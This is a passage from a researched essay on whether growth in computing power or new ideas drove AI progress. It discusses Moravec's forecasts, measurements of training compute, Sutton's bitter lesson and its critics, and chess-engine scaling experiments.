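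The inference from past progress to future progress is the least secure step. In 2012 it meant generalising from image and speech recognition to intelligence as a whole, and nothing about AlexNet showed that larger networks would learn to reason or hold a conversation. GPT-3 made the inference much stronger because one network handled many tasks, and later systems added to the evidence. Albanie cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that the best model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. That length rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. The rise is strong evidence against an early plateau, but it does not show how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from better methods.

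Under Shulman's comment, AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy asked whether support vector machines, which won the ImageNet contest before AlexNet, could match modern image classifiers with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Another commenter, Mark Xu, replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms extend the range. On Xu's account, hardware can drive progress only if researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it, which he expected them to do at a fairly predictable rate. The argument depends on that assumption, but the success of neural networks supports it with evidence from only one major change of method.

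### Hindsight, missing details and moving dates

Anyone looking back from 2020 could choose the forecaster, and even the forecast, that fitted best. Moravec alone had made several. In a 2004 account, he recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a brain-equivalent computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received. Gwern's case uses Moravec's 1998 paper, which drew on two more decades of data.

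Gwern's best argument against luck as the explanation is that there were few forecasters to choose from. He writes that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Luck is a less convincing explanation when a group that small is right against the majority than when one forecaster among thousands is. But a fair test would also count the small groups whose unpopular theories failed, which Gwern does not attempt. He concedes that, as far as he knows, nobody predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did.

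Hardware forecasters have also been criticised for overlooking data and not naming the winning method. The criticism about data is only partly fair to Moravec. In his 1998 paper, he describes a speech recogniser that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, and he predicts that large computers will process "large training sets" for robots. He foresaw that programs would learn from examples, but his dates did not depend on when enough examples would exist.

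The complaint is stronger on method. Gwern lists Moravec among the "diehard connectionists", meaning believers in neural networks, yet in 1998 Moravec preferred more specialised designs for robots. He also expected intelligence to develop through machines that see and move, whereas GPT-3 learned from text alone. His defenders can reply that a forecast about resources need not name the invention that will use them, just as someone can extrapolate chip speeds without knowing how engineers will make the next chip. That defence works, but it limits his credit to predicting that more compute would make AI much more capable, since he was largely wrong about how this would happen.

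Moravec's expected date for humanlike machines also slipped, from about 2028 to about 2040. Shulman attributed the delay partly to the end of Dennard scaling, the trend that had let engineers shrink transistors and run them faster without the chip using more power. Price-performance then grew more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil had expected. Yudkowsky was less forgiving, and suggested that by 1998 Moravec had simply updated a "wrong argument" after watching ten more years pass.

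Moravec's 1998 forecast for hardware, 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s, has held up much better. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a GPU costing about $10,000 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the price was within a factor of ten of Moravec's forecast at the start of the decade he had named. This is his clearest success, but the forecast was about computer prices, and even his critics could have accepted it without agreeing with him about AI.

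### Which rival views lost ground

Evidence favors a theory over a rival only if the rival made that evidence less likely. The revival counted most against McCarthy's view that AI already had enough computing power. As Moravec recalled, McCarthy joked that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet were about three million times as fast as the 1-MIPS machines in McCarthy's laboratory. A brilliant program for those machines may still be possible, but nobody has found one, and the breakthrough came after computing power had grown by roughly as much as Moravec had called for.

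The revival also counted against researchers who expected hand-written knowledge or specialised designs to stay ahead, as Albanie had in his own field. To a lesser degree, it counted against those who expected to build intelligence one part at a time. Gwern attributes this view to DeepMind and calls it the "weak scaling hypothesis". It holds that each part of the brain needs its own algorithm, which researchers must invent before they can scale it up. GPT-3 was evidence against this view because a single simple design acquired many skills that nobody had built in. GPT-3 did not refute the view, since language might have been unusually easy to learn from text.

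Gwern also discusses a subtler objection from the computer scientist Jim Gray. In 1999 Gray said that, by the usual hardware estimates, supercomputers should be close to human intelligence, and joked that human-level AI should appear "any day now". He concluded that the field was missing something "very fundamental". Gwern replies that neural networks already existed, but nobody was training them on supercomputers. Gray was right that the software then running on those machines would not lead to AI, but probably wrong that the solution was still completely unknown.

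The events of 2012 to 2020 did much less to separate compute-centric views from the view that AI needs compute, data and new ideas. On both views, neural networks should improve as computers get faster. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blogger's response to Albanie, accepts that compute is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, because language models have a limited design. The success of AlexNet and GPT-3 is consistent with compute being necessary but not sufficient, since both also relied on large datasets and on methods that people had to invent.

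Even Gwern now treats the question as partly open. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions that Gwern drafted with AI models, still refers to Moravec's "vindication", but it also asks whether his forecasts most underweighted raw speed, memory bandwidth, training data, algorithmic progress, energy or the willingness to spend.

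## What did measurements of training compute find?

Gwern and Shulman both argued from how much compute had grown. Chip prices show how much compute researchers could have bought, but the compute they used to train their systems grew far faster after 2012. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured this growth in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), and other researchers have since revised the figures several times.

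### Counting AlexNet's operations

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute. They measured compute because it was "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data were hard to track. They counted the compute used to train single models, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because they thought this measure was the best guide to how powerful the leading models were.

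One of their two methods works from the network's design. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process an image. As in the calculation for GPT-3, each counts as two operations and the backward sweep triples the total. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million images 90 times:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because it started from less rounded numbers. The other method works from the hardware. AlexNet's two graphics cards ran for about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that they averaged 33% of their peak speed:

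2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and the two results are closer than that. Both calculations cover one successful training run of one network, and leave out failed experiments and the other six networks whose predictions the Toronto team averaged to win the contest.

### Growth before and after 2012

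The largest system in the 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training in 2017 used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's. Across the systems that Amodei and Hernandez examined, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold each year.

In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum on older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years.

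Moravec attributed the long stall to shrinking budgets, which he said had kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS until 1990. OpenAI's addendum refers readers to his account but concludes that the field's booms and busts had little effect on the compute used for training. Both could be right, because Moravec was describing the whole field, most of which did not train networks, and a researcher can increase training compute by running the same machine for longer. OpenAI's data are also too sparse to show steady growth, since its chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, a network from the late 1980s that learned to pronounce English text.

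### Hardware improvement and spending

If training compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about 7-fold between 2012 and 2018. It actually grew 300,000-fold, about 43,000 times as much. Part of the difference came from chips designed for neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing units. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

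Their figures for Xception, a later image-recognition network, show how this worked. Its training used 60 graphics cards for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Compared with AlexNet, that is 30 times as many cards, each 5.4 times as fast, running for 5.5 times as long:

30 × 5.4 × 5.5 ≈ 890 times AlexNet's training compute

Faster cards therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the newer cards cost more, their gain in speed overstates the fall in the price of computing.

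This is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate price-performance alone. Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, so a forecaster in 2012 who assumed a constant budget and a two-year doubling would have expected a training run of AlphaGo Zero's size in the late 2040s, but it happened in 2017. Forecasters can add an assumption about spending, but then they are predicting what companies and investors will do, which they can't infer from trends in chip prices.

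### Could the growth continue?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that spending could not keep up with the growth in training compute for long. The price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest training run had to rise tenfold in little more than a year for the trend to continue. If costs rose at that rate from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which Carey put at about $10 million, a single run would cost $20 billion in about four years, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. In five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. Specialised chips might make computing much cheaper and add a few years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

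In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) reported that the trend in training compute had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

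*AI and Compute* (2022), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded instead that training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, almost without a break, up to GPT-3. The arithmetic supports Lyzhov. At that rate, training compute would have doubled 27 times in the roughly 92 months between AlexNet and GPT-3, reaching about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 200 times what GPT-3 used.

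### Later estimates

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) explained both the rapid growth and the stall in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as OpenAI had. In their data, training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of models, including AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, with far more compute than the previous trend. OpenAI had drawn a single line from small early systems to these few large ones, which made growth look faster. Lyzhov had looked only at the largest runs, where growth was slower after the initial jump.

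When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period and ignored the division into two groups, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original result. So OpenAI had measured growth in those years fairly well, but those years were unusual. The division is less certain. They first chose the large-scale models by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match, and they said they were not confident in it. They found no sudden jump at AlexNet, and their results barely changed whether they started the deep learning era in 2010 or 2012.

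In 2024 Epoch AI, with about three times as much data, found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. It recommended a figure of four- to fivefold for recent years. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3 at fourfold a year, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute actually used were 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. But the fourfold rate was chosen with hindsight. Data from before GPT-3 gave rates between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models one counted. Extrapolating at those rates to GPT-4's release date gives anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

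By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models, those that use the most of it, had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table gives the main estimates in the same units.

| Source | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | Older learning systems, 1959–2012 | About 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI | Large systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
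| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems, 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

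Higher spending still accounts for most of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar has bought 1.49 times as much chip performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending contributes about three quarters of this growth and cheaper computing the rest. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated slower growth of 3.5-fold a year, with 2.6-fold from spending and 1.35-fold from cheaper computing, which is almost the same split.

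Epoch AI also separated the physical causes of growth in training compute, using 63 frontier models published since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long and had chips 1.41 times as fast. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because beyond that it makes more sense to wait for better hardware and methods. Developers would then have to buy chips even faster to maintain the trend. So far they have kept increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, although this covers more than training.

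### How reliable are the data?

All these trends depend on which systems researchers count. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". Sevilla and colleagues required a system to advance the state of the art and to be notable, for example with over 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onwards they relied on their own judgement, because citations take years to accumulate. They acknowledged that these choices favour large, recent models. They also excluded five systems that used unusually little compute. These methods are reasonable for studying how large training runs grew, but cannot be used to show that successful research needs large runs.

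The 300,000-fold figure ends with AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left that system and a related program out of its main frontier trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Leaving out game-playing systems has less effect on OpenAI's doubling time. The largest remaining system on OpenAI's chart, a Google translation network from 2016, used about 15,000 times AlexNet's compute. That is still a doubling every three and a half months, although OpenAI had to guess how much data the production version used.

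Developers often do not disclose their training compute. Sevilla and colleagues listed unpublished models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown after 2016, and the problem has since become worse at the frontier. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but only 2.8-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Any larger unreported runs would raise both figures.

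OpenAI itself listed influential results that had used little compute. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017. By OpenAI's estimate, training it took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which was 16 times as much as AlexNet but about a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero a few months later. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights, needed less than a seventh of AlexNet's compute. The inventors did not need large training runs to find these ideas, though the ideas became far more valuable when others used them in such runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model with downloadable weights, using about a fiftieth of its compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 had used six years earlier.

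### Why growth in compute does not show what caused progress

OpenAI's chart shows how much compute each system used, but not how well it performed. It also doesn't resolve the difficulty that Shulman acknowledged, because research effort was growing alongside compute.

The success of neural networks also caused some of the growth in compute. The figures Carey used suggest that the price of computing was falling more slowly in 2012 than in earlier decades, but neural networks had begun to outperform other methods, which gave companies a reason to buy more chips. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that AI experiments before 2018 were small relative to the available compute, and that developers scaled them up quickly after seeing good results. If so, the steep rise after 2012 was partly a result of the revival and cannot also be its original cause.

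Even if compute did drive progress, its rapid growth might be discouraging. Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that anyone who had underestimated how fast compute was growing must also have overestimated what each increase achieved. An observer who had credited AI's progress since 2012 to a 7-fold increase, or about three doublings, should spread that progress across about 18 doublings after learning that the increase was 300,000-fold. Garfinkel noted that people usually take fast-growing research spending as a bad sign in other fields, such as drug development, where costs have risen sharply while the output of new drugs has stayed steady.

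Garfinkel's argument is weaker if AI needs a known threshold of compute, because faster growth in compute would then mean the threshold is reached sooner. He accepted this but doubted that anyone could show both where the threshold was and that reaching it would be almost sufficient for AI. AlphaGo Zero illustrates the difficulty. Carey calculated how much compute a human brain would use in 18 years, taking Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed as 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. AlphaGo Zero's training had already used about nine times that amount, but it produced a program that could only play Go.

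AI's abilities have also begun to improve faster without a matching change in the measured growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, rose by 6 points a year for earlier models and by 14 points a year after September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI describes training compute as growing at a steady fivefold a year over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The new method probably mattered, but compute may have contributed too, since reasoning models also use more of it to produce each answer.

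The causes of a more recent acceleration are harder to identify. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, meaning their error in predicting unseen text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had fixed problems that prevented larger training runs, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. If so, both compute and ideas contributed, and the loss figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

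## What is the bitter lesson, and does the history of AI support it?

Records of training compute cannot show whether compute or ideas drove AI's progress, but Richard Sutton thought the history of AI research could. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that 70 years of research had shown that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

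### Sutton's argument

Researchers usually work as if the compute available to them were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at once, and researchers find it satisfying. But within a few years computing becomes far cheaper. The built-in knowledge stops producing gains, and it complicates the program in ways that make the extra compute harder to use. Someone else then gets better results with search, which means examining many possible actions and their consequences, or with learning. Sutton called the lesson bitter because these methods beat the one researchers preferred.

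Sutton claims that this pattern has recurred throughout AI, and that the ultimate reason is the falling cost of computation, a generalised Moore's law. He advises researchers to work on methods that keep improving as compute grows, and to build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered. He could be right about the history but wrong about the cause, for instance if search and learning won mainly because of better ideas or more data. His advice could also suit someone planning a career but not someone who needs a working system this year.

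Compute-centric forecasts depend most on the causal claim. It supports their choice of compute as the variable to forecast from, but it doesn't imply any dates. It also accounts for only part of the recent growth in training compute, most of which came from higher spending.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second on 480 special-purpose chips. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) illustrates why this takes so much compute. With ten choices at each turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. Deep Blue's builders expected ten times the speed to add about 200 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated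 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76% against them.

Sutton presents the match as a defeat for researchers who relied on human understanding of chess. But Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who published notes on the essay, points out that Deep Blue scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One rule gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if the pawn might soon capture something. According to Deep Blue's designers, that rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. So Deep Blue combined massive search with a great deal of chess knowledge. Sutton's description better fits AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

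The defeated researchers may also have had a different goal. Bailey (2019) argues in *The Wrong Classroom* that the field chose chess because people assumed a machine would have to think as humans do to master it. Deep Blue refuted that assumption, but its victory was much weaker evidence that search would produce intelligence in general.

In Go, search alone achieved less. After each player has moved once, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000. Programmers relied heavily on hand-written Go knowledge until 2006, when a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, brought programs to advanced amateur level on a small board. The algorithm judges a position by playing out many games from it, partly at random, and uses most of its computation on the moves that look best. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of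 the world's strongest players, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because it had about 75 times as many processors and its chips were 100 times as good.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton called AlphaGo "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s that learned by playing itself, though he added that AlphaGo had a new way of searching. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and AlphaZero became stronger without them. Go is therefore Sutton's best case, although DeepMind also changed the network and the learning method when it removed the human games.

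### Speech and vision

In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the parts of a sound, and calculate which chain most probably produced the recording. These models estimate the probabilities from recorded speech, and they needed much more computation than the other methods. Sutton reports that the hidden Markov models won, that statistics gradually took over language processing, and that deep learning later improved speech recognition with still more computation and less built-in knowledge.

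The hidden Markov model was a new idea, and systems that used it usually kept pronunciation dictionaries written by people. These systems and the neural networks that followed learned from speech that people had transcribed. Sutton gives no figures for compute or data in speech, so this case supports his account of which methods won but not his explanation of why they won.

Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or SIFT features, a hand-designed description of distinctive points in an image. Sutton writes that the field has discarded all this, and that modern networks use only convolution and certain invariances. AlexNet depended on GPUs, but also on newer ideas such as ReLUs and dropout. Human knowledge also remained in the labels and in the team's decision to train on altered copies of the images, such as mirror images, which they knew would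 still show the same object.

### The objections of Brooks and Nielsen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. His main example is convolution, which people designed because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's design and the training procedure, and they encode what they want the network to learn in the labels.

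Brooks thought vision networks needed more built-in knowledge. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for lighting that changes the colours a camera records. Brooks thought that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network this correction would build in knowledge just as much as programming the correction directly.

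Brooks's other objections concern the resources that networks need. They may need millions of examples to learn what people can learn from a handful, and only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. He also noted that Moore's law was slowing and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that progress made this way was not sustainable. So far the expense has excluded most universities, as he said, but it has not stopped progress, because companies have been willing to pay.

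Nielsen accepts more of Sutton's argument. He agrees that researchers underestimate how much search and learning gain from cheaper computing, and he expected that effect to last for decades. But he objects that "ultimately" could mean a general method will win in five years or in a hundred. He guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. For the next five or ten years, the best choice might be human knowledge, raw compute or a mixture.

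Nielsen also thinks Sutton's examples are selective. Engineers build pocket calculators from explicit rules, and human understanding has advanced integer factorisation (splitting whole numbers into primes) far more than Moore's law has. Excluding such problems as not AI would come close to defining AI as whatever resists explicit programming. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that even within machine learning, some particle physics calculations are almost hopeless until researchers build the relevant symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

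### Can the claim be wrong?

Sutton's defenders can answer Brooks by distinguishing general structure from knowledge of a domain. Convolution makes a network treat every part of a picture alike but contains nothing about dogs or stop signs. Deep Blue's rule about rooks, by contrast, is useless outside chess. Sutton never asked for systems without design. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

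This distinction is reasonable, but it has no sharp boundary. Convolution relies on a fact about images, and it would be a poor choice for data in which position changes the meaning. A commenter on Brooks's post proposed a more useful test, which is whether the built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones. A fixed value for a rook can be wrong in some positions, whereas the assumption that a dog remains a dog when it moves across the picture is almost never wrong. The commenter admitted that such constraints are hard to find.

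Without such a test, no evidence could count against the thesis. If a system with built-in knowledge is winning, defenders of the thesis can say that the long run has not arrived. If the system keeps winning, they can reclassify its knowledge as general structure. The physics calculations illustrate this problem, because symmetries could count either as expert knowledge or as the "certain kinds of invariances" that Sutton allows.

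The claim that only compute matters in the long run is too vague to test, but a narrower version is testable. Researchers would name a piece of knowledge in advance, train systems with and without it, and increase the compute for both. Sutton's argument implies that the advantage of the knowledge should shrink and eventually reverse. The move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero imperfectly resembles this experiment, and the defeat of Albanie's specialised vision networks also fits the prediction. The historical claim therefore has real support when it concerns specific kinds of knowledge, stated in advance.

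### Compute's share in five fields

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much compute contributed to progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. An R² of 100% would mean every system lay on the line. As a check, they repeated the analysis with first differences, comparing changes in performance with changes in compute from one observation to the next.

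| Field | Gain from 10 times the compute | R² | R² using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

The straight lines mean that steady improvement required exponential growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains half or more of the improvement in these fields, but R² cannot establish that. If better programs and faster computers each added 20 Elo points a year, and computers became ten times as fast every decade, a chart of ratings against compute would show a gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase. The line would be perfectly straight and R² would be 100%, even though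 compute had caused only half the gain.

Analyzing changes instead of levels removes this shared trend, and the chess figure falls from 88% to 3%. Thompson and colleagues point out that this check is severe, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. Random differences between programs also lower the figure. The estimated effect of compute itself holds up well in Go, at 209 Elo points for a tenfold increase, but falls to 93 in chess.

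Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineers' experiments as evidence that more compute causes better results. The US weather agency, for example, tests whether running its computers longer improves a forecast. They also argue that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments show that compute improves results, but not how much of past progress it caused. Some of the data are also limited. The oil result comes from one company, and the protein result from five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers they reviewed reported compute. Rezende credited recent progress in protein folding to a combination of machine learning and expert knowledge.

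### Old and new chess programs

Swapping programs and computers avoids the problem of shared trends. If hardware caused most of the progress in chess, an old program should become nearly as good as a new one on a modern computer, and a new program should lose most of its advantage on an old computer. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, after a discussion with Shulman, offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

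In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already tested a new program with little compute. Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, played 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. Hippke limited how many positions it could examine and worked out which past computers could have examined that many. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 1994 desktop PC with a 486 processor. Moravec had estimated that Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much, though converting special-purpose chips to MIPS is very inexact. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish would have played at a rating of about 3,000 on a good 1997 PC.

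Better programs therefore made up for two to three orders of magnitude less compute at most, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on much slower machines, so part of the improvement depended on reasonably fast computers. Hippke did not run the program on a real 486 and gave it more memory than many old machines had. Stockfish's developers also test new versions against old ones on modern computers, so modern hardware helped them find a program that would have run on older machines.

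Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program. It reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish needed half as much compute to play that well. Neural-network programs can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, so the more general method gained the advantage only with more compute, as Sutton's argument predicts. The result also qualifies Nielsen's guess about 1997. A PC of the time could apparently have run a strong neural-network program, but Leela's developers trained it on modern computers.

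The reverse experiment, running old software on new hardware, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. New hardware clearly had not made up for old software, but the gap between the two programs can't be measured when one loses every game.

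Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Between those releases, a good processor for under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish, while the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms 50–70%, depending on the ratings used. Counting doublings gives a similar split, with three from hardware (2³ = 8) and five from software (2⁵ = 32), or 38% and 62%.

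In the same experiment, 8 times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. That corresponds to about 209 points for a tenfold increase, fairly close to Thompson and colleagues' estimate of 242. Their estimate was therefore plausible, even though their 88% share did not measure compute's contribution. Hippke used only games of 30 seconds or less, and later warned that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer", because the split changes with the number of years between programs and each further increase in compute adds less.

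Both versions of Stockfish rely on search, so the experiment cannot show whether general methods beat human knowledge. It does show that better software contributed at least as much as faster hardware within a method that scales well. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that even this would reveal much about AI as a whole, since chess is far from a typical problem.

### Are large language models an example?

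Many researchers cite language models as the best example of the bitter lesson, since a simple method improved greatly with scale. Sutton is less sure, and told Patel that these models are clearly a way to use massive computation, but also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run short of human text and be outperformed by systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another approach that relied too much on human knowledge. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast he called them both a positive and a negative example. He also objected that their weights stay fixed while people use them, so they learn nothing lasting from those conversations.

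Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that in practice this approach has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the human knowledge. AlphaGo fits this claim poorly, because it started from human games and still beat the best players, and DeepMind was later willing to train without those games.

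Patel develops this reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but may have been a necessary step towards better sources of energy. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Patel argues that the models could not have learned this from scratch, because without first learning from text they would not have found any correct answers for the training to reward. He accepts that language models' lack of continual learning is a gap, and expects their successors to follow Sutton's ideas.

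Sutton says animals learn from experience without being shown what to do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, challenged the comparison with animals on the grounds that evolution had already shaped their brains, as Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. On that view, animals do not start from scratch either, and training on human text might give models some of what evolution gave animals.

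Other critics think language models count against the lesson. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) separates a "soft" reading, that methods using computation have historically beaten those using human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Rogers argues that language models work because of the scale of human data, not just computation. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the billions of dollars developers spend on experts who write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, except that the experts now supply examples instead of rules.

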